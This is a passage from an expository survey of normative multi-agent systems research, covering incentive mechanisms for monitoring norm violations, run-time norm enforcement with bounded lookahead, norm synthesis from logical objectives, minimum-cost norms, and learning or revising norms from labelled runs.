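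An uninvolved agent pays the reward, which keeps the number of tokens constant. If the operator collected the fees and paid the rewards, monitors who happened to find many violations would bring so many tokens into the system that nobody would need to monitor. If they happened to find very few, most agents would be unable to afford to post. Since the violations are accidental, each agent pays as much on average as it would if violators paid for their own mistakes.

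An agent gains 1 unit of value when its posting appears and loses a smaller amount, α, when it checks someone else's. To avoid running out of tokens before its next chance to post, it volunteers to check whenever its holdings fall below a threshold. To choose that threshold, it has to estimate how many others will volunteer. If everyone else uses the threshold *k*, the distribution of tokens settles into a steady state, so the agent can predict how much competition it will face. The higher *k* is, the more competition there is, and the higher the agent's own best threshold. Alechina and colleagues argue that there is then some *k* above zero that is an agent's best threshold when everyone else uses it too. In a large system of patient agents, nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating from it.

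In this equilibrium someone always volunteers to monitor. The paper assumes that a check always reveals a violation, so enforcement is perfect. There is also an equilibrium with a threshold of zero, in which everyone posts and nobody monitors. The paper suggests that the operator announce the intended strategy and ask agents to follow it.

### The simulations and free riders

The theorem applies to "sufficiently large" systems, so they ran simulations to find out how large. There were two tokens per agent, a threshold of five and a 20% chance that a submission was bad. They described the state of the system by the fraction of agents with no tokens, with one token, and so on, and measured its Euclidean distance from the predicted steady state. Over a million rounds, the distance stayed below 0.005 with 1,000 agents and below 0.05 with 100. Even from the most unequal starting point, the system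 came close to the steady state within about five rounds per agent.

They also tried taking one token from each of five agents instead of five from one, which seems fairer. This moved the steady state by 0.152 and left more agents with no tokens, though they had expected no difference. The new distribution was as stable as the old one.

In all these simulations, the agents follow the threshold strategy because they are programmed to. Self-interested agents might not choose it, since the incentive looks weaker than the proof sketch implies. The argument comes from an earlier token system for file sharing, in which the token went to whoever did the work. In this system the token goes to a random agent, so an agent that never monitors still receives tokens.

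The mechanism's rules imply that, with the simulated settings, a free rider would have a token about 60% of the times it was picked to post, compared with about 69% for an agent that monitors. To gain those nine percentage points, the agent has to do about one check for each posting it submits. For a patient agent, monitoring is better than free riding only if the effort of a check is less than about a tenth of the value of a posting. The theorem assumes only that the effort is less than the value of a whole posting. Glancing at an image might take little enough effort, but checking a long article for defamation probably wouldn't.

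### Deliberate violations

Agents may also break the rules on purpose, because a bad posting is worth more to them than a good one. In that case no equilibrium has perfect enforcement. If monitors caught every bad posting, nobody would submit any. Monitors earn tokens only by finding violations, so they would stop checking, and agents would again gain by submitting bad postings.

Alechina and colleagues therefore let some submissions through unchecked. Suppose a bad posting is worth 2 to an agent and a good one 1. If the operator checks a random half of submissions, chosen after the agents submit them, a bad posting gets through half the time. It is then worth 1 on average, the same as a good one, so agents have no reason to prefer either.

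The operator also sets a target for the share of bad submissions, say 1%, and pays monitors 100 tokens for each one they find. If the observed share rises to 2%, the operator checks 75% of submissions, which makes bad submissions unprofitable. If it falls to 0.5%, the operator stops checking, and they become profitable again. The operator doesn't want the share to fall below the target because monitors need bad submissions to find. At the target, half of the bad submissions go unchecked and appear on the site, which amounts to 0.5% of all submissions.

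The operator can make violations as rare as it likes by lowering the target, but a lower target means larger rewards. At a target of 0.1%, a monitor earns 1,000 tokens for discovering a violation and needs 1,000 checks on average to find one. Some other agent must also hold 1,000 tokens to pay that reward.

The operator also has to know how much a bad posting is worth to the agents. If it is worth 3 to some of them, checking half of the submissions won't deter them, because a bad posting still has an expected value of 1.5. They will keep submitting bad postings until the operator checks two thirds of submissions.

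### Collusion, malice and matters of opinion

A monitor can't gain from a false accusation, because it has to supply evidence that others can check quickly, and it can gain from concealing a violation only if it is protecting an ally. In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, a longer version of the 2016 paper, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) work out how large a coalition the system can tolerate. The chance that the monitor belongs to the submitter's coalition must be lower than the target share of bad submissions. With 1,000 agents and a target of 1%, this allows coalitions of up to 10. The limit rises to 101 if two monitors have to approve each posting, and to 217 with three. They expect three to be enough in practice, but each extra monitor adds to the work of checking.

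Agents that want to cause damage are a bigger problem. In the decentralised version, the agents themselves keep track of everyone's tokens and the system stops if they disagree, so a single agent can halt it by lying about the accounts. Standard protocols for reaching agreement can prevent this if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, or with any number of malicious agents if messages carry cryptographic signatures. Alechina and colleagues believe that the rest of the system would cope well with irrational or malicious agents, but have not proved it.

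Agents gain little by returning under a new identity, because newcomers start with no tokens. But newcomers can still wait for other agents' fees, so the free-rider problem applies to them too.

Whether a Wikipedia edit violates a norm is often a matter of opinion, so a monitor can't prove a violation. For such cases, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, use a randomly chosen committee. A member who votes against the majority pays a token, and one who correctly predicts a majority for "unacceptable" earns tokens. If each member misjudges one submission in ten, a committee of ten accepts about one bad submission in 7,000. However, the combined cost of ten checks must be less than the value of a posting, or taking part makes no sense. It is also an equilibrium for all members to always vote "acceptable" without looking, but Alechina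 and colleagues expect agents to vote honestly because most agents want the norm to work.

These mechanisms cover only norms that forbid single actions or the states that result from them. They could not enforce the marketplace's payment rule, where a violation depends on what happened earlier and on a deadline.

### Looking ahead before intervening

The website can discard a bad posting because someone checks it before it appears. With other norms, a violation may already be unavoidable by the time anyone notices it. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study guards that regiment norms while a system runs. After each step, the guard checks what could happen within a fixed number of further steps and blocks moves that would lead to a violation.

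Their example has six states, which could represent a robot at a junction. The left corridor has two dry sections and leads to a flooded room that the robot can't leave. The right corridor leads to a charging dock. In this model, the robot can't turn back or wait in a corridor. The norm requires it to stay dry.

A guard that looks three steps ahead detects the flooded room from the junction and blocks the left corridor. A guard that looks only two steps ahead lets the robot enter the first section, then detects the flooded room and blocks the only way forward, leaving the robot stuck. If the robot could wait safely in every dry place, looking one step ahead would be enough.

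A guard that looks far enough ahead can enforce a safety norm, such as staying dry, by blocking every run that violates it and no others. For a norm like this one, the guard never has to look further ahead than the number of states in the system. Norms that require something to happen eventually are harder to enforce. If the robot must reach the dock at some point but has no deadline, a guard that always lets it wait may let it wait forever, but one that makes it leave after ten steps rules out runs in which it would have left after eleven. The guard can therefore enforce the norm only by forbidding some acceptable behaviour.

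For simple safety norms, the operator can also compute in advance which states the system must avoid. An algorithm starts with the states that violate the norm and repeatedly adds every state from which all steps lead into the set. For the robot, this set consists of the flooded room and both sections of the left corridor. The guard then only has to look one step ahead and check whether the next state is in the set. Computing the set takes polynomial time in the size of the transition system.

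Both methods need a complete model of the system and assume that the guard has observed everything that has happened so far, so they can compensate for limited foresight but not for imperfect observation. On the ringway, for example, a guard with the camera described earlier would have no record of whether a car had passed position 2 at 60 or 70.

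## Computing norms from a goal for the whole system

A run-time guard can enforce a norm only after someone has written it. In norm synthesis, the operator states an objective and an algorithm looks for a norm that achieves it. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz first formalized this problem in 1995. In their version, a useful social law lets agents get from one important state to another whatever the other agents do. Dell'Anna and colleagues note that deciding whether a useful law exists is NP-complete.

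A social law has no memory, so it always forbids the same actions in the same state. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example where this is not enough. A producer can serve one customer at a time, and two customers keep placing new orders. When both are waiting, a law can forbid serving the first, forbid serving the second, or leave the choice to the producer. Either ban shuts out one customer forever, and without a ban the producer may keep serving the same one. A norm that alternates between the customers solves the problem, but it needs memory to track whose turn it is. For objectives in computation tree logic, deciding whether a suitable norm with memory exists is EXPTIME-complete.

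### The norm as an extra player

*Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) extended this to objectives in ATL*, which can express what particular groups of agents can bring about. A dynamic norm in this paper is a finite automaton. At each step it reads the state of the environment, outputs a set of forbidden action-agent pairs, and updates its own state. Because each pair names an agent, a norm can forbid one driver from speeding and allow another to. The algorithm requires information about the agents' available actions and the effects of those actions, but not about the agents' goals.

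There are infinitely many automata, so the algorithm can't simply try them all. Instead, it treats the norm as a player in a game, an idea adapted from an earlier paper by Perelli (2019), in *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*:

1. Add a "normative agent" to the system. Each of its moves is a set of action–agent pairs to forbid.
2. Record the chosen set in the state, and remove the forbidden actions from the other agents' options.
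3. Put "the normative agent has a strategy such that" in front of the objective.
4. Model-check the resulting formula. If it is true, the algorithm returns a strategy for the normative agent. This strategy is a finite automaton that outputs forbidden pairs, so it can be converted directly into a norm.

Step 3 needs ATL* with strategy contexts, an extension of ATL* in which the normative agent's strategy stays fixed while the other agents choose theirs.

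In the paper's two-agent example, agent 1 can only wait, while agent 2 can wait or ask. If agent 2 asks, *work* holds in the next state, and if both wait, *rest* holds. The objective is for agent 1 to get two consecutive moments of rest after every moment of work. Without a norm, agent 2 can prevent this by asking at every step.

The paper gives a norm with three states. In *q0* it forbids nothing, and it moves to *q1* when it reads *work*. In *q1* and *q2* it forbids agent 2 from asking. When it reads *rest*, it moves from *q1* to *q2*, or from *q2* back to *q0*.

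As printed, this norm fails. When *work* first holds, the norm is still in *q0*, so agent 2 can ask again immediately and no rest follows. The norm must already forbid asking in *q0* if *work* holds. With that correction, it behaves as follows:

| Step | Environment | State of the norm | May agent 2 ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *work* | *q0* | no |
| 2 | *rest* | *q1* | no |
| 3 | *rest* | *q2* | no |
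| 4 | *rest* | *q0* | yes |

Agent 1 now gets three moments of rest, one more than the objective requires. A norm that returned from *q1* directly to *q0* would be enough.

The general construction has a similar delay. The normative agent's choice restricts the other agents only from the next step, so the normative agent can't forbid anything in the first step, although a norm can. Splitting each step in two and letting the normative agent move first fixes this without affecting the complexity results.

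### Permissions and prohibitions

Alechina and colleagues single out two kinds of objective. One, a strategic permission, requires that certain agents *can* bring something about. For example, each ambulance must have a strategy for parking in its designated place at the hospital whenever it is ready to park. A norm can achieve this by forbidding everyone else to park there.

A strategic prohibition requires that certain agents have no strategy for bringing about a given outcome. In the paper's example, a group of juvenile delinquents must not be able to organise a road race. Forbidding everyone to drive fast would achieve this, but it would slow down ambulances. If the operator adds a permission for ambulances to drive fast, the algorithm has to find a more selective norm, such as a speed limit only for the delinquents. Without such permissions, the algorithm could return a norm that forbids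 far more than necessary.

The road-race formula is also weaker than it looks, because it means only that the delinquents can't *guarantee* a race whatever the other drivers do. If another driver could block the street, the formula would be true without any norm, but a race could still take place whenever nobody blocked the street. To rule out a race, the operator has to write that all the agents together have no strategy for reaching one.

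Synthesis takes at most double exponential time (2EXPTIME) for permissions and triple exponential time (3EXPTIME) for prohibitions. The difference comes from how often the problem switches between "there is" and "for every". For a permission, there must be a norm and a strategy for the ambulances that work against every behaviour of the others. For a prohibition, there must be a norm such that for every strategy of the delinquents there is some behaviour of the others that prevents the race. The extra switch adds an exponential. If the prohibition names all the agents, as the stronger road-race formula does, no others remain to respond and the bound drops to 2EXPTIME.

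Triple exponential growth means roughly 2 to the power 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which already has 78 digits when n is 3. These are upper bounds for the worst case, and Alechina and colleagues conjecture that their general bound can't be improved. Even setting up the game takes a lot of computation, because with ten agents and three actions each, the normative agent has about a billion possible moves at every step. The method might work for a single crossing with a few simple actions, but not for a city's traffic.

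Searching for a norm is easier if the norm has no memory. Galimullin and colleagues show that for ATL-D, a logic that describes granting and revoking actions, deciding whether some change of bounded size achieves an objective is NP-complete.

An operator may also want to achieve a new objective by removing existing norms. For example, a city with a uniform limit of 20 mph might want to let ambulances drive faster. The algorithm can try every subset of the existing norms, which takes up to 1,024 checks for ten norms and about a billion for thirty. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the objective, because checking an ATL* formula is already that hard. Removing the speed limit might bring back the road races, so the operator should include the old objectives in the new one.

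### The cheapest norm

Many norms may achieve the same objective at very different costs. In *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*, Alechina, Logan and Perelli assign a cost to forbidding each set of action–agent pairs. This cost can represent the operator's expense, the agents' loss, or both.

Their example resembles the crossing described earlier, except that agent 1 can travel back and forth between north and south, and agent 2 between east and west. A traffic light alternates between two states, one that forbids agent 1 to go and one that forbids agent 2 to go. The objective is for agent 1 to have a strategy for avoiding a crash and crossing back and forth forever.

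Suppose agent 1 is an ambulance, so stopping it costs 100, while stopping agent 2 costs 1. The alternating light then costs up to 100 per step. A permanent red light for agent 2 also meets the objective and never costs more than 1 per step, but agent 2 can then never cross, since the objective doesn't require that it can. If the operator requires that agent 2 can also keep crossing safely, the norm has to stop the ambulance at some point, and the highest cost per step returns to 100.

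Limiting the highest cost of any step does not make synthesis harder. The algorithm deletes all the normative agent's moves that cost more than the limit and then proceeds as before. Binary search can find the lowest possible limit, assuming that forbidding more never costs less. If costs are additive, stopping both agents costs 101, so seven runs of the algorithm are enough.

The highest cost does not reflect how often the operator incurs it. A short lockdown in a pandemic, for instance, may have a high cost per step but a low average cost over time. Perelli's 2019 paper made a related distinction between costs that arise once, when a restriction is first used, and costs that arise every time it is used.

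When costs are averaged, there may be no best solution. Suppose the operator wants to make crashes impossible, so the light must stop one of the agents at every step. If it stops the ambulance once every *n* steps and agent 2 the rest of the time, the average cost is 1 + 99/*n*. This is 50.5 for the alternating light and 1.99 for a light with a cycle of 100 steps. A longer cycle always lowers the average, but no cycle brings it down to 1.

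The paper proves that a lowest average cost may not exist, using a simpler system where the norm must make something happen infinitely often. For every *n*, there is a norm with *n* states and an average cost of 1/*n*, but no finite norm has an average of 0. A norm that incurred a cost only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would have a long-run average of 0, but it would have to measure ever longer gaps, which a finite automaton can't do.

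If the operator accepts an average within 0.01 of the optimum, a norm with 100 states is enough in this system. Suppose the objective is for one group to have a strategy for a temporal goal. Alechina, Logan and Perelli prove that if some norm achieves this objective, there is a finite norm that does so within any chosen margin of the optimum. They prove this by treating the normative agent and the group as one player against everyone else, and applying a known theorem about games with running costs.

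A norm chosen only for its low average cost could make agent 2 wait a very long time. The operator can prevent this by adding a deadline to the objective. If agent 2 must get a turn at least once every ten steps, the light with the lowest average cost stops the ambulance exactly once in ten steps, and that average is 10.9.

### When the model or the objective is wrong

A synthesised norm is correct for the model, which may differ from the real crossing. In the model, a car gets across in one step. If a real car takes two, the alternating light lets agent 2 set off while agent 1 is still in the middle. With a more accurate model, the algorithm could add a phase in which both lights are red, but it can't detect that the model is wrong. The norm also depends on the complete state of the environment at every step, which the monitors in the previous section may not provide.

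Both papers treat only regimented norms, which agents cannot violate, whereas a real driver can go through a red light. The 2022 paper says that its method can easily be modified to produce norms with sanctions, but the 2025 paper leaves enforcement to future work. As in the earlier crossing example, whether the objective still holds under a fine depends on how much the agents are willing to pay, and the method is designed to work without assumptions about that.

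Even with perfect regimentation, a strategic permission guarantees that agents can do something, but not that they will. In an example from Perelli, two agents share files, and each wants to keep downloading the other's data. They can both do this if they both upload, so a permission for the pair is true without any norm. But if neither uploads, neither can get any data by starting to upload alone, so uploading nothing is also a Nash equilibrium. Perelli's method can find norms that rule out such equilibria in at most triple exponential time, but the operator has to know the agents' goals.

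### Learning norms from labelled runs

Norms can be computed from recorded runs of a system when there is no reliable model of it. A city, for example, may have plenty of accident records but no reliable model of its traffic. In *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2022), Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues extend their earlier work on finding norms from runs labelled good or bad. The algorithm looks for a conditional norm that every bad run violates and no good run violates.

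In their example, heavy lorries sometimes crash into a barrier at the bottom of a steep street with a blind corner. The bad runs contain lorries doing more than 15 mph on the steep stretch, while the good runs contain slow lorries and fast cars there, and fast lorries elsewhere. A norm that fits is (*lorry on the stretch*, P(*lorry on the stretch above 15 mph*), *off the stretch*). The city could not just forbid crashes, because drivers directly control their speed but not whether they crash.

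Finding such a norm is NP-complete. It is in NP because one can guess which states count as the condition, the forbidden behaviour and the deadline, and then quickly check the guess against all the runs. Dell'Anna and colleagues show that the problem is among the hardest in NP by translating a standard logic puzzle into labelled runs. The puzzle asks whether clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*" can all be true at once.

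The runs force a state *s* to be the condition and a state *t* to be the forbidden behaviour. Each variable has two more states, one for "true" and one for "false", and the labels ensure that exactly one of them is a deadline. The clause "*x* or *y* or not *z*" becomes a good run that goes from *s* through "*x* true", "*y* true" and "*z* false" to *t*. This run obeys the norm only if at least one of its three middle states is a deadline, because a deadline lifts the prohibition before the run reaches *t*. A suitable norm therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

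If the run *s1, s2, s3* is good and *s1, s1, s2, s3* is bad, no conditional norm can separate them, because a conditional norm can't depend on how long the system stays in *s1*. In other cases, no single norm works but a set of norms does. The set needs at most one norm per bad run. Finding such a set is also NP-complete.

The same holds for minimal revision, where the algorithm looks for a norm that fits the data and is as close as possible to the existing one. This is useful if people have already accepted the existing norm. One way to measure closeness is to count the alternatives that the revision adds to or removes from the norm's three formulas.

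Without a model, nobody can prove that the new norm will achieve the objective. The labels show which runs went badly but not why. If all the lorries that crashed happened to be red, a ban on red lorries could fit the records as well as a speed limit. Drivers may also respond to a new norm in ways the old records don't contain.

For practical use, the group developed a faster method that accepts some errors. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues tested it on a simulated motorway in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*. The method generates norms that forbid more than the original, less than the original, or something different, and picks the one that classifies the most runs correctly. They ran 100 simulations with 1,500 vehicles each, and labelled a vehicle's run good if its emissions and travel time stayed below set limits.

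The original norms classified 54% of runs correctly on average. Revising them to forbid less raised this only to 56%, while forbidding more raised it to 75% and forbidding something different to 78%. The original norms were random, so they were probably easier to improve than rules designed by a traffic engineer. Across all their experiments, accuracy rose by about 30% on the data used for the revision but only about 13% on new runs. Accuracy measures only how well a norm separates good runs from bad ones. It does not show how far emissions would fall once the norm was in force, especially as a quarter of the simulated drivers ignored the norms.

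Another option is to keep the norm and change the fine while the system is running. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz do this in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* on a simulated ring road where, for example, the fine for driving faster than 50 km/h is €100. A Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on each other, learns from observed traffic how obeying each norm affects queues and travel times under each set of conditions, such as heavy traffic or an obstacle on the road. The method then adjusts the fines using an estimate of how much different drivers would pay to speed or to drive too close to the car ahead. It quickly found the best fines in the simulations, but Dell'Anna and colleagues assumed this estimate was accurate.
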